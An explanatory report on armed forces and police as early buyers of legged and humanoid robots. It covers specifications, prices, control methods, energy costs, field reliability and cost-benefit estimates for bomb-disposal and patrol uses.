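# Armed forces and police as early buyers of legged and humanoid robots

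## What legged and humanoid robots are

Legged robots move by stepping instead of rolling. Most of the ones that armed forces and police use have four legs and stand about as high as a large dog. Engineers call them quadrupeds, but most people call them robot dogs. A humanoid is a robot with a torso, two arms and roughly human proportions, usually on two legs, though some makers put the upper body on a wheeled base. Both are types of ground robot, a term for any uncrewed machine that moves on land, and many ground robots use wheels or tracks. Armed forces and police use quadrupeds to patrol fences, look inside buildings before people go in, and approach suspected bombs. Their interest in humanoids is newer and has so far led to small trials. In a few trials, legged robots have carried weapons.

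Military interest in walking machines dates back to at least the 1960s, when General Electric built a "walking truck" for the US Army. It was a hydraulic machine, controlled by a human operator, that was meant to haul heavy loads over rough ground. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala et al., 2026), a review of the field, counts it among the ancestors of today's robots. The roboticist Marc Raibert later turned the field from machines that are stable at every instant to machines that keep their balance by moving, as a running animal does. His company, Boston Dynamics, used Pentagon research money to build BigDog and the larger LS3, both four-legged load carriers. The robots on sale now are much smaller, and they are electric rather than hydraulic.

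### Machines, loads and prices

Wheels and tracks are the simplest way to move a robot. A tracked robot needs only two drive motors, one for each track, and it stays in place when they stop. American troops took the PackBot, a small tracked robot with a camera and an arm, to Afghanistan and Iraq to inspect caves and roadside bombs. Wheeled and tracked robots have trouble with stairs, rubble and gaps. A legged robot can step over obstacles, climb stairs and balance on a small patch of ground, but it uses more energy and is more complex.

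The best-known quadruped is Boston Dynamics' Spot, which weighs 33.8 kg with its battery and carries up to 20.43 kg, according to the company's *Spot Specifications*. When Spot went on general sale in 2020, The Robot Report's *Spot commercial availability a milestone for quadrupeds* gave its base price as $74,500, including two batteries, a charger and a tablet controller. The extra equipment a police force needs, described in Boston Dynamics' *Government & Public Safety Kit* (2023), raises Spot's weight to 50.5 kg and its walking height from about 60 cm to just over a metre. Spot can still climb a 30 cm step with this equipment.

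Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a more military robot than Spot. At 51 kg it is half again as heavy, and its 10 kg payload is half as large, but it is tougher. Ghost Robotics' *Versatility in Motion* gives an operating range of −40 to 55 °C, though the robot cannot start from cold below −20 °C. It also gives a weatherproofing grade of IP67, which means that the robot keeps out dust and survives a short time under water. Spot's public safety kit has the lower grade of IP54, which protects against splashes. Users can also swap the Vision 60's legs in the field within minutes. Both robots carry far less than the strongest quadrupeds, whose payload Frey and colleagues put at 180 kg.

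Humanoids differ more widely from one another. The new electric Atlas, also from Boston Dynamics, is 1.9 m tall, weighs 90 kg, and can lift 50 kg briefly or 30 kg for longer. It has 56 degrees of freedom, or independent directions in which its joints can move, compared with Spot's 12. Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026) gives these figures. The G1, a much smaller humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, is 1.32 m tall, weighs about 35 kg, has 23 degrees of freedom and starts at $13,500.

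The Phantom, made by the American start-up Foundation Future Industries, is the humanoid most openly intended for military use. The first version, the MK-1, is 1.8 m tall and weighs 80 kg. Foundation lists its payload as 40 kg in one place and 20 kg in another. According to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, field trials showed that the MK-1 could not carry heavy loads and had too little protection against damp and dust. Foundation says that the Phantom MK2, which it unveiled in November 2026 and plans to start producing early in 2027, will carry 91 kg.

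List prices can be misleading. The cheapest G1 can walk, but a laboratory that wants to program the robot has to buy a different version, for which MIT recorded a quote of $60,000 in December 2025. Foundation's chief executive told Reuters in July 2026 that the company charges the US government $300,000 for each Phantom and leases the industrial model for about $100,000 a year. Three years of the lease would cost about as much as one military robot, so the price gap may be smaller than it looks. Boston Dynamics does not advertise a price for Atlas, nor does Ghost Robotics for the Vision 60.

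### How a legged robot walks

It is easiest to begin with a single joint. An electric motor produces torque, or turning force, roughly in proportion to the current through it, and a gearbox multiplies that torque. If *k* is the motor's torque constant, *N* the gear ratio and *i* the current, the torque at the joint is about

τ ≈ N · k · i

Ordinary motors spin fast but produce little torque, so designers of older robots chose a large gear ratio, *N*. The rotor's inertia also acts on the joint through the gears, and its effect grows with the square of *N*. A highly geared leg is therefore stiff, and its gear teeth take the impact each time the foot lands. In a running quadruped, the upward force from the ground can reach three times body weight. For a robot of Spot's mass, that would be about 1,000 newtons, the weight of a 100 kg person.

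Makers solved much of this problem with wide, flat motors that deliver enough torque with little gearing. The resulting joints are backdrivable, meaning that pushing on the foot turns the motor. Because little force is lost in the gears, the robot can control the force in each leg by setting the motor current, without a separate force sensor. Frey and colleagues link the recent boom in quadrupeds and humanoids to this design and to the release of open-source plans for such motors.

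The robot then needs an estimate of its own posture. Encoders measure the angle of every joint. An inertial measurement unit, like the one in a phone, measures how fast the body is rotating and accelerating. The onboard computer combines these signals many times a second to estimate how the body is tilted and how it is moving.

Legged robots are hard to keep upright. A table is stable because its centre of mass lies above the area between its feet, and early walking robots stayed stable the same way by moving slowly and lifting one foot at a time. A quadruped loses this stability when it trots, because it stands on two diagonal feet and the area between them is little more than a line. A humanoid loses it at nearly every step. Both are always starting to fall and catching themselves with the next foothold, which makes balancing on two legs harder than on four, especially on rough ground.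 This is why the G1 that MIT bought came with a gantry to hang it from.

For years engineers wrote by hand the rules that keep a legged robot from falling. The most successful method, model predictive control, uses a simplified physical model of the robot to plan the best forces for the next moment, applies the start of the plan and then plans again. It works well when the model is accurate, but loose gravel or a wet ramp can make it inaccurate, and a more detailed model takes too long to compute in real time.

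Developers now usually train the walking controller in simulation, by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error against a score. The controller is a small neural network, typically with fewer than 10 million adjustable numbers where a large language model has billions. At each instant it takes in the joint angles, the motion of the body and often the shape of the ground ahead, and it puts out a target angle *q\** for each joint. A simpler motor controller turns each target into a torque, usually with a rule such as

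τ = k_p (q\* − q) − k_d q̇

where *q* is the present angle and q̇ its rate of change. The joint then behaves as if a spring were pulling it towards the target and a damper were slowing it. The simulator computes what the robot's body does next, and the training program awards points for moving as commanded and takes points away for falling or wasting effort. After thousands of hours of simulated practice, the developers copy the network to a real robot.

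A simulator never matches reality exactly, and most of the skill in training a controller is in closing that gap. One method is to vary friction, weight and other conditions at random during training, so that the controller cannot rely on any single value. This makes it robust but a little mediocre everywhere, because it learns an average solution. Another is to measure the real machine and correct the simulator. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) did this for Boston Dynamics' robot, using a search algorithm to adjust the simulator's unknown physical values until its data resembled data from the hardware. The resulting controller ran a real Spot at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the top speed of the standard software, so the speed limit on Spot's specification sheet is due in good part to software and caution.

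Commercial robots often mix the two approaches. Since release 4.0 of its software, Spot has combined reinforcement learning with model predictive control, according to Boston Dynamics' *Reinforcement Learning with Spot*. The older predictive controller still handles what it does well, and the learned part covers strategies that are easy to simulate but hard to describe. Nobody can yet prove that a learned walking controller is safe in every situation. Frey and colleagues find a wide gap between what these robots can do in practice and what formal guarantees cover, which matters for a 50 kg machine on a crowded pavement.

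A layer above the walking controller maps the surroundings and plans routes. Depth cameras measure the distance to nearby surfaces, and lidar uses laser pulses to build a three-dimensional map over longer ranges. Spot has five pairs of depth cameras with a range of about two metres, so at its normal top speed of 1.6 metres per second it can detect an obstacle a little over a second before reaching it. The Vision 60 can carry a lidar unit and use its map to navigate where there is no GPS signal. The motor loops update 200 to 1,000 times a second, the walking controller 50 to 200 times, and mapping and route planning fewer than 30 times. At the top level, a person gives instructions with a tablet or a pair of joysticks, connected by Wi-Fi, mobile network or radio.

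### Who is in control

Suppose a quadruped patrols the fence of an air base at night. Under teleoperation, a guard in a hut steers it by joystick while watching video from its cameras. The joystick sends the requested speed and direction to the walking controller, which works out every footstep. Collision-avoidance software can keep the robot from walking into a parked truck. The patrol needs one person's attention throughout.

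The guard can instead walk the robot around the fence once, record the route and have the robot repeat it every hour. *Boston Dynamics Spot Robot*, a description by the reseller MFE, presents Spot's Autowalk as a tablet feature for recording and replaying missions. The Vision 60 can also replay routes, and it can run missions that a user writes as a script. The robot will go around the truck and return to its path. If its cameras pick up a person by the fence, the software can mark the location on a map, but the guard decides how to respond.

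A robot that chose its own actions would do much more when patrolling the same fence. It would notice a cut in the wire, work out that the cut mattered, leave its route to search nearby, and decide whether to challenge an intruder or call for help. Walking ability is no longer the main obstacle. Frey and colleagues argue that current robots cross rough ground increasingly well but don't understand what the things around them are or what they mean.

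Police and military robots today are normally teleoperated or follow a set route, though this can be unclear when companies call them "autonomous". Ghost Robotics (2025) describes its robots as supporting both autonomous and remote-controlled missions, and the company advertises "fully autonomous operation" for the Vision 60, but the feature it describes is navigation through a mission that a person has set up. Humanoids add arms and hands, which are harder to control from a tablet, so an operator can also drive Atlas with a virtual-reality headset. Its maker also offers an autonomous mode for factory work such as sorting parts. Foundation claims that its new control software can learn a single physical task from as few as 60 human demonstrations, which would make a robot quicker to teach but would not by itself let it choose its own tasks.

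### The makers and their customers

Boston Dynamics, owned by the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, began making the production version of Atlas in January 2026. It had already found customers for the year's entire output, with the first robots going to Hyundai and Google DeepMind (Boston Dynamics, 2026). Ghost Robotics, in Philadelphia, sells to armed forces, public safety agencies and industry. Janes (2023) reported that Japan's ground and air forces were to receive its quadrupeds for perimeter security and reconnaissance. Unitree, in Hangzhou, launched its first quadruped in 2017 and is now a leading maker of cheap humanoids. Its steadiest customers are universities and research groups, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026). Its Chinese rival AgiBot shipped the most humanoids of any company in the third quarter of 2026, and UBTECH, also Chinese, rose to third, according to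 figures from the research firm Counterpoint in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Foundation, a San Francisco company started in 2024, has $24 million in Pentagon research contracts and sent two Phantoms to Ukraine for testing in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that on 30 October the company failed to pay its staff on time.

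Ghost Robotics and Foundation seek military customers, while Unitree's robots go mostly to laboratories and Atlas is going to a car company. It is therefore not obvious whether armed forces and police are the main early buyers of legged and humanoid robots or only the most conspicuous ones. Counting machines may also mislead, since one Phantom at the government price brings in as much money as 22 basic G1s. If armed forces and police are the main buyers, their needs will shape the machines, public money will support some makers until factories and households buy in quantity, and the law on weapons and police surveillance will affect the whole industry from the start. Otherwise, soldiers and police officers will mostly be adapting robots designed for other customers, and will inherit any security flaws in them.

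## What legs gain and cost in the field

Soldiers and police had small tracked robots long before robot dogs, so the case for legs rests on places that tracks and wheels reach badly or not at all, such as stairs. *LEVA* (Arnold, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a robot for carrying loads over rough ground, notes that a wheeled robot can manage a step only about as high as the radius of its wheels, and that its load tilts and shakes as it climbs. A robot with wheels 28 cm in diameter could therefore climb a step of only about 14 cm, which is lower than most stairs. Spot can climb steps of up to 30 cm, enough for ordinary stairs, kerbs and some rubble. Both Spot and the Vision 60 are less than 60 cm wide, so they fit through a normal doorway.

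Legged robots also climb stairs fairly reliably, at least on a course laid out in advance. In *Stop to Decide* (2026), a quadruped followed a line along an inspection course with a corridor and stairs, without building a map. It finished 18 of 20 runs, in 77 seconds on average. Neither failure happened on the stairs. In one, the robot was late in finding the line again near the last obstacle, and in the other it drifted and an operator had to step in. With only 20 runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

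A legged robot needs an arm to open a closed door. Ghost Robotics released one for the Vision 60 in December 2025, and its chief executive, Gavin Kenneally, told Janes that the company had worked from feedback by the US Army, Marine Corps and Air Force, which wanted help with bomb disposal and breaching (forcing a way into a building). The arm reaches one metre and can hold 3.75 kg at half that distance. According to Ghost Robotics, it weighs 10.6 kg, slightly more than the robot's 10 kg payload, which leaves no capacity for other equipment.

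A humanoid's hands could in principle do much more, because door handles, tools and vehicles already suit the human body. On ships, for example, people hold the rail to climb steep ladders with narrow treads. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Reuters that humanoids could become useful in buildings, tunnels and ship interiors if their balance, perception and endurance improve. Two hands and two feet "could, in theory, combine mobility, climbing and manipulation", Chou said in Baptista's *From dance floor to war* (2026).

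### The energy cost of walking

A parked truck uses no fuel, but a standing quadruped has to keep its motors working to hold itself up, and once it walks it loses energy each time a foot hits the ground. Engineers measure the result as the cost of transport, which is the power a machine uses divided by its weight times its speed:

CoT = P / (m · g · v)

Here *P* is the power in watts, *m* the mass in kilograms, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *v* the speed in metres per second. The units cancel, so the ratio is comparable between small and large robots. A cost of transport of 0.6 means that moving the robot one metre forwards takes 60% of the energy needed to lift it one metre.

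A hypothetical 50 kg robot that walks at 1 m/s with a cost of transport of 0.6 draws 0.6 × 50 × 9.81 × 1, or about 294 W. With a 1.2 kWh battery, it can walk for about 4.1 hours and cover 14.7 km. With a 20 kg load, it draws 412 W and can walk for 2.9 hours, assuming that the cost of transport stays the same.

This leaves out the cameras, computers and radio, which draw power whether or not the robot moves. Boston Dynamics says Spot's 564 Wh battery lasts about 180 minutes with the motors off, which implies a draw of roughly 188 W. The table adds that to the illustrative robot's power draw.

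| Illustrative 50 kg robot at 1 m/s, 1.2 kWh battery | Power | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 294 W | 4.1 h | 14.7 km |
| Walking with a 20 kg load | 412 W | 2.9 h | 10.5 km |
| Walking, with sensors and computers on | 482 W | 2.5 h | 9.0 km |
| Walking with the load, sensors and computers on | 600 W | 2.0 h | 7.2 km |

Walking more slowly shortens the range. At 0.5 m/s the legs use half the power but the electronics use as much as before, so the unloaded robot can walk only 6.4 km on its battery.

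The manufacturers' figures are similar. Boston Dynamics says Spot can walk for about 90 minutes, or 60 minutes when it powers a payload. At its top standard speed, it would cover at most 8.6 km or 5.8 km, respectively. Ghost Robotics says the Vision 60 can walk for 3.15 hours at 0.9 m/s, or about 10 km, but warns that terrain and payload will change this. *RAIBO2* (Lee, Youm and colleagues, 2025) plots range against battery size for existing quadrupeds, and its trend line gives about 10 km for a 1.2 kWh battery.

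Lee and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, also built a quadruped that does far better. RAIBO2 completed a 42.195 km marathon in 4 hours 20 minutes on 1,280 Wh, with a cost of transport of 0.25, below their figure of 0.37 for a human. To reduce its energy use, they worked out where the energy went. At 3 m/s, two thirds became heat in the motors and their electronics, 13% was lost to gear friction, and only about 6% was lost to foot impacts. So they used light legs and low-loss circuits, and trained the robot to walk with its legs nearly straight, which reduces the torque at the joints. RAIBO2's control computer, motion sensor and other basic systems drew only 29 W, but a patrol robot with cameras, lidar and a video link would need much more.

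Range has improved quickly. In *Learning-based Design and Control for Quadrupedal Robots with Parallel-Elastic Actuators* (2023), ANYmal, a Swiss quadruped, walked 2.64 km around a running track before its battery died, and 3 km with springs fitted to help its joints.

Hills reduce these distances. Ounally, Pierre and Laconte (2026), in *Energy Prediction on Sloping Ground for Quadruped Robots*, drove a Unitree B1 over ramps and grass with slopes of roughly 5° to 20°. Going uphill, energy use rose steadily with the gradient. Going downhill took less energy only when the robot faced forwards, and it always took some, because the legs lose energy at every impact. Walking sideways across a slope used more energy than walking forwards. Their simple model fitted the measurements only loosely, but a robot patrolling a hillside clearly should not be expected to reach its advertised range.

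Charging also limits how much ground a robot can cover in a day. The Vision 60 needs about three hours of charging after three hours of walking, so a base would need two to keep one always on patrol. Spot takes two hours to charge fully at 25 °C and three and a half at 35 °C. If each robot runs its battery down and then charges it completely, a continuous patrol needs three Spots at 25 °C and four at 35 °C.

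### Wheels, tracks and drones

Wheels are far more efficient than legs on flat ground. Arnold and colleagues compared several load-carrying robots, including their own LEVA, which has wheels on the ends of its legs.

| Robot | How it moves | Own mass | Maximum load | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Matic 06 | Wheels, flat floors only | 145 kg | 600 kg | 0.08 |
| KOMODO02 | Tracks | 110 kg | 100 kg | 0.52 |
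| Barry | Four legs | 48 kg | 90 kg | 0.7 |
| LEVA | Wheels on legs | 85 kg | 85 kg | 0.15 to 0.23 |

Some of these figures are estimates from data sheets, at different loads and speeds, so only the large differences mean much. The tracked robot is not much more efficient than the legged one. Tracks waste energy by skidding sideways whenever the vehicle turns. Barry can also carry nearly twice its own weight, which neither the tracked robot nor LEVA can do. Legged robots have become much more efficient since the hydraulic BigDog, which had a cost of transport of 15, about twenty times Barry's.

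Small drones are faster than any of these machines, and rubble and ditches don't slow them. An ordinary camera drone flies at over 10 m/s for half an hour or more, but it carries little and uses power the whole time it is in the air. Ghost Robotics says its Vision 60 can stand still for 21 hours with its sensors, computer and radio on, which suits it to watching a gate or a road. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) presents legged robots as a complement to drones that fly below the treetops. The field study used ANYmal, a quadruped, to measure trees in Finland, Britain and Switzerland. The robot saw less because its sensors sat lower than a drone's or a person's eyes and tall undergrowth hid the ground ahead, but it could return to the same plots by day or night.

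The same study names price as perhaps the main obstacle to adoption, since a quadruped costs about as much as a professional laser scanner. Upkeep is harder to compare because makers rarely publish how often parts fail. A quadruped has many more motors than a tracked robot, so more can go wrong. A unit in the field can quickly swap the Vision 60's legs, battery and sensor heads if it has brought spares, but how often those parts fail matters just as much.

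### Wheels on legs

A robot with a powered wheel at the end of each leg can roll along a road and then step up a kerb. An early version ran alongside an ordinary legged ANYmal in an underground robotics contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Rolling in the Deep* (2019) reports that the wheeled robot averaged 0.5 m/s, more than twice the speed of the legged one. In *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024), a successor covered kilometres of city streets at an average of 1.68 m/s. It was three times as fast as a legged ANYmal and had a 53% lower mechanical cost of transport, though the legged robot's figures came from a different course.

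Mechanical energy figures count only the work that the motors do on the joints and wheels, so they can overstate the advantage of wheels. *WaveForward* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared feet, driven wheels and unpowered casters on a Unitree Go2 over a 1.1 km campus route. Both kinds of wheel cut the mechanical cost of transport by about 90%. The robot used 91 Wh of battery energy on feet and 41 Wh on casters, which it pushed along by swinging its legs like a skater. With driven wheels, it drew less power than on feet but moved more slowly. At its average speed and power, it would have needed about 83 Wh for the same distance, only slightly less than on feet.

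The gain for humanoids is also uncertain. *X2-N* (2026) describes a humanoid that can walk or fold its feet into wheels. At 1 m/s it drew 173 W walking and 111 W rolling, but the reported cost of transport differs far more, at 1.65 against 0.32. Power and cost of transport should differ by the same factor at the same speed and weight, so the robot may have walked more slowly than commanded. The power readings are the safer guide, and by that measure the robot still used less power on wheels.

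Wheels add weight at the end of the leg, where it is hardest to swing. A Unitree B2-W has to lift each leg in turn to move sideways, according to *A Reconfigured Wheel-Legged Robot for Enhanced Steering and Adaptability* (2025). Under full load, the X2-N's folding mechanism failed in a tenth of its changes from wheels to feet, mainly because of worn parts. Armed forces are still interested in wheeled legs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* that an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W, a four-legged robot with wheels, appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia.

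### Noise

The US Marines turned down an engine-powered walking load carrier partly because of its noise. Electric robots are quieter but not silent. Cao, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Acoustic Noise*, put a sound meter on a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, and walked it at 0.5 m/s over wood, carpet and tiles. With the manufacturer's controller, the noise averaged 79 dBA (decibels adjusted for human hearing). Standing still with only a fan running, the robot made about 55 dBA. Most of the walking noise came from the feet hitting the floor.

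The meter was about half a metre from the feet. Sound in the open falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so at 8 metres the same robot would measure about 55 dBA. That is a little quieter than normal conversation but easy to hear in an empty building at night. A heavier patrol robot would probably be louder.

Cao and colleagues then trained a gait that lowers the feet more gently, which reduced the average to 65 dBA. The robot lost some speed in this quietest setting. *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (2025) also reports that quieter walking made a robot less robust, which is a bad tradeoff for a machine that may have to cross rubble.

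### Falls, mud and lost signals

*Robot Crash Course* (2025) calls falling "an inevitable possibility" for legged robots and describes a controller that softens the impact and sets the position in which the robot lands. Ghost Robotics instead made the Vision 60 able to walk upside down.

The forest study gives the best picture of how often things go wrong outdoors. ANYmal made 16 trips through woodland while a safety operator walked behind with a remote control. The robot moved by itself for more than 80% of the distance, and most interventions lasted under 20 seconds. But across all the trips there were 67 interventions in 4.1 km, or about one every 60 metres. In summer undergrowth in an English wood, there was one every 33 metres. On one trip the robot sank into a bog up to its body and the team had to end the mission. Another time it tripped and fell in dense plants while a person was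 steering it. The trips took place in 2023 and 2024, and newer software may do better, but neither cameras nor lidar could have detected the bog.

ANYmal and the Vision 60 both have IP67 weatherproofing, so rain is less of a problem for them than soft ground or frost. The Vision 60 can't charge below 0 °C, so a unit in a cold place needs a heated shelter for both the robot and its charger.

Radio is a weaker point. In the forest the robot's built-in Wi-Fi did not reach far enough for the operator to follow the mission, so the team set up a network of relay radios, usually four. Concrete and steel also weaken a signal, and an enemy can jam it. The Vision 60 accepts mobile networks, satellite links and outside radios, which gives its user more choices but does not prevent jamming. A cable avoids jamming, though it can snag on corners and stairs. A robot on a recorded route can continue without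 a link, but nobody can help it if something blocks the way. The robot in the forest needed one intervention every 60 metres, so it would not get far there without a link.

### Humanoids outside demonstrations

Humanoids share all these problems and have fewer hours in the field. Baptista's Reuters report describes them as "energy-intensive and unreliable outside controlled demonstrations". In the same report, Aaron Johnson, a professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, says the many variables on a battlefield challenge a robot's abilities in ways that nobody can predict.

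In *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, the robotics researcher Walia (2026) is more optimistic about the hardware, arguing that the mechanical problems of humanoids are largely solved. Walia's evidence is the Tiangong Ultra, which ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in Beijing in August 2026, faster than Usain Bolt's record. At that speed the robot lands hard on every step and has milliseconds to correct its balance, so the run does show that motors, gears and control software can now perform at a very high level. But a running track is flat, dry and uniform, unlike the battlefield Johnson describes, and several robots fell at the same games. The trial of Foundation's humanoids in Ukraine was closer to field conditions, and there the problems were damp, dust and weight.

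For simple reconnaissance or supply missions, Chou told Reuters, quadruped, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper than humanoids and easier to deploy in large numbers. Foundation's price to the US government for one Phantom humanoid would have bought four Spot quadrupeds. But the basic Unitree G1 humanoid costs less than a fifth of Spot's launch price. The programmable G1 comes much closer to Spot's price.

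## Why armed forces and police might buy first

Legged robots still have short ranges and often need help outdoors. Factories and households can wait for better ones, but armed forces and police arguably have reasons to buy now. They gain more than other customers from keeping people out of danger, and a robot can do that even if someone has to steer it. They also expect to lose equipment. Armed forces pay for research years before there is a product, and they pay high prices for small numbers of machines.

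### What these buyers want

The best of these reasons is that robots can keep people away from danger. During the Iraq war, soldiers using handheld explosive detectors had to get too close to the bombs they were looking for. So John Parmentola, who managed the US Army's research laboratories, had a team mount a detector on a PackBot. "I saw enough pictures of Soldiers blown up", he told Aylward (2018) for *How many robots does it take?*, an Army magazine article. But this is a reason to buy any machine that can reach the bomb, including a tracked robot or a drone.

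Keeping people at a distance from danger also takes time. In *Small Ground Robots Effectiveness and Acquisition Strategy*, Colonel Brian Bedell simulated a US infantry company fighting al-Qaeda in a district of Baghdad, with and without one small tracked robot per squad. The company with robots had 57% fewer casualties, but its operations took up to 40% longer. A simulation can't show how real fighters would have adapted to the robots, so the casualty figure is probably less reliable than the general finding that robots slow a unit down.

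Most civilian buyers want a robot to save labour, and one that needs its own driver doesn't. An army can accept this because the driver is out of the line of fire. According to Bedell, US forces teleoperated every ground robot they used in Iraq and Afghanistan. Each robot needed its own operator, who had to watch a screen and lost track of what was happening nearby. If the enemy was close, another soldier had to guard the operator, so a robot could occupy two people while doing the work of one.

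Armed forces are also used to writing off equipment. Bedell doubted that a small robot costing nearly $100,000 deserved a full repair and upgrade programme, since it was likely to suffer battle damage or become obsolete. This argument is strongest for cheap machines, though, which usually come from makers with large civilian sales. One Vision 60 costs about as much as 100 of Unitree's basic Go2 robot dogs.

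Military research funding gives only limited support to the idea that armed forces might buy first. Armed forces pay for prototypes that no company would fund alone, but research agencies such as DARPA do not equip troops, and the services that do may not want the resulting robots. The research can also benefit other customers. Martina (2026) reported for Reuters, in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, that Unitree drew on US Army-funded work for its best-selling quadrupeds.

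Martina puts the price of the Vision 60 at more than $165,000. Bomb disposal robots also sold at high prices. In 2010 iRobot, the maker of PackBot, sold 871 robots to government and industrial customers at an average of about $107,000, and 1.27 million home robots at an average of $189 (iRobot 2011). Government and industrial work, including spare parts and research contracts, brought in $171.6 million, or 43% of the company's revenue. High prices made the military an important customer for iRobot, but home robots brought in more revenue and had a higher gross margin, 40% against 31%.

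Police forces have only some of these reasons to buy. They deal with bombs and armed suspects, but much less often than an army at war, and they rarely pay for robotics research. iRobot's annual report for 2011, *Form 10-K*, describes police and first responders as users of its robots, but the company had sold most of its 4,500 tactical robots to the US military.

### A simple buying rule

A buyer can compare these gains and costs over a year. The robot is worth buying if the harm it avoids and the labour it saves are worth more than the robot and its operators cost:

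N · r · V + L > P / T + M + O

Here *N* is the number of dangerous tasks a year that the robot does instead of a person, *r* is the chance that the person would have died on each task, and *V* is the value the buyer places on preventing a death. *L* is the yearly pay of the people the robot frees for other work. On the cost side, *P* is the robot's price, *T* is the number of years it lasts, *M* is the yearly cost of upkeep and *O* is the yearly pay of its operators. The rule leaves out injuries, which would favour the robot, and lost time, which would count against it.

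For a Vision 60, *P* is at least $165,000. Bedell assumed that a small military robot's chassis, arm and radio would last at least six years. Spread over six years, the price is $27,500 a year. If upkeep is 20% of the price, which is a guess, it adds $33,000 a year, for a total of $60,500 a year, not counting the cost of operating the robot. The examples below set *V* at $10 million, a little less than US federal agencies use when they weigh the costs of safety rules.

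### A bomb squad

Suppose a police bomb squad answers 50 calls a year. The technician who steers the robot is the one who would otherwise have put on a protective suit and walked up to the package, so *L* and *O* cancel out. The robot is then worth buying if

50 · r · $10,000,000 > $60,500

The chance of death on each call therefore has to be more than about 1 in 8,300. A wartime bomb squad would easily exceed that, but a squad in a quiet city might not if nearly all its calls are for abandoned bags.

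Most squads already have a tracked robot, so a quadruped adds value only on calls the tracked robot can't reach. If there are five of those a year, the chance of death on each has to be more than about 1 in 830 to justify buying the quadruped. Such calls happened in Iraq in 2006, when technicians put on bomb suits only where the terrain kept the robot out, according to the *NDIA Briefing* (2007) by the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which managed these robots for the Pentagon. But some tracked PackBots could climb stairs, so there may be few calls that only a legged robot can reach.

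The same presentation allows a rough check of the rule in war. In 2006, robots in Iraq went on 30,000 missions and found and cleared 11,100 bombs, and 150 robots were damaged beyond repair. US forces had about 4,000 ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan that year. At iRobot's 2010 average price, and assuming the same lifetime and upkeep as before, each robot would cost about $39,000 a year and the whole fleet about $157 million. The fleet would have been worth its cost if it prevented 16 deaths that year, or roughly one for every ten robots destroyed.

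Army officials claimed much more than that. Skinner (2015) reported in *AUVSI 2015* that the Army had lost some 800 robots in combat by 2015, and that its programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Dring, counted each one as a soldier not killed or injured. His count is surely too high, because troops without robots would have blown up some suspicious objects from a distance and driven round others. But the purchase makes sense even if only one in ten of those robots saved a soldier from death or injury.

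### A guard post

Most guard duty is not very dangerous, so a patrol robot has to pay for itself by saving labour. A post staffed round the clock needs 8,760 hours of work a year. One person works about 1,800 hours after leave, training and sickness, so the post needs about 4.9 full-time people. Assuming each costs $60,000 a year in pay and benefits, the post costs $292,000 a year. Keeping one Vision 60 on patrol at all times takes two robots, because they need time to charge, and the pair costs $121,000 a year.

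| Arrangement | People, per post | Robots, per post | Total, per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on foot | $292,000 | none | $292,000 |
| One operator for each post | $292,000 | $121,000 | $413,000 |
| One operator for two posts | $146,000 | $121,000 | $267,000 |
| One operator for four posts | $73,000 | $121,000 | $194,000 |

With one operator per post, the base pays for the robots and saves nothing. It starts to save money when each operator covers about 1.7 posts. With four posts per operator, it saves $98,000 a post, but someone still has to go and look when a robot finds a hole in the fence. If the four posts share one extra guard position, staffed around the clock, the saving falls to $25,000 a post.

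Teleoperation is good enough for a bomb squad but not for a guard post, where one person has to supervise several robots at once. Recorded patrol routes make such supervision possible on easy ground, but a robot that needed help as often as the one in the forest study would keep an operator fully occupied. Fixed cameras are also a cheaper way for one person to watch a long fence, so a walking robot has to be useful in places that cameras can't cover.

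### The robots of Iraq and Afghanistan

The PackBot and TALON robots are the best precedent for an early military market. Bedell traces both to a DARPA programme begun in 1998 to develop small, agile robots for war and disaster relief. Their makers, iRobot and Foster-Miller, took robots to the ruins of the World Trade Center in September 2001, and US forces soon wanted them to search tunnels in Afghanistan.

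The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office counted 22 ground robots in 2003, 162 in 2004, 1,800 in 2005, 4,000 in 2006 and 5,000 in 2007. In 2004 no single company could build all 162, so the office bought from five. Foster-Miller took from 2001 to 2007 to deliver its first 1,000 TALON robots but delivered the next 1,000 in 13 months, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *2,000th TALON Military Robot Deployed*.

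Military buyers were in a hurry. Parmentola's team chose the PackBot for its explosive detector after two hours of presentations and had a tested prototype within 90 days. The military ordered 120 and eventually bought more than 200. Bedell estimates that forces in the field acquired about 80% of their ground robots through an urgent-needs process that bypassed normal procurement. Units often received robots only on arrival in the war zone, with no manuals and little time to train.

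Officials' totals for the fleet vary. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's head of procurement, said in 2014 that more than 7,000 robots were deployed overseas (Vergun, 2014, *Smarter ground robots partnering with Soldiers*). That is more likely the number the Army had bought over the years, and Aylward gives 7,000 as the number purchased. In 2010 the project office had fielded over 6,000 robots since 2004 but had only about 2,750 in the two wars (Jaczkowski, 2010, *Advanced Planning Briefing to Industry*). Bedell's figure of well over 10,000 deployed by 2009 conflicts with the project office's count.

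The spending figures are more consistent. PBS's *Military Expanding Role of Robots on the Battlefield* gives an average price of $100,000 to $200,000, so 6,000 robots would have cost between $600 million and $1.2 billion. IDGA's *Army Seeks to Unleash a New Breed of Robot* reports that the Army invested more than $700 million.

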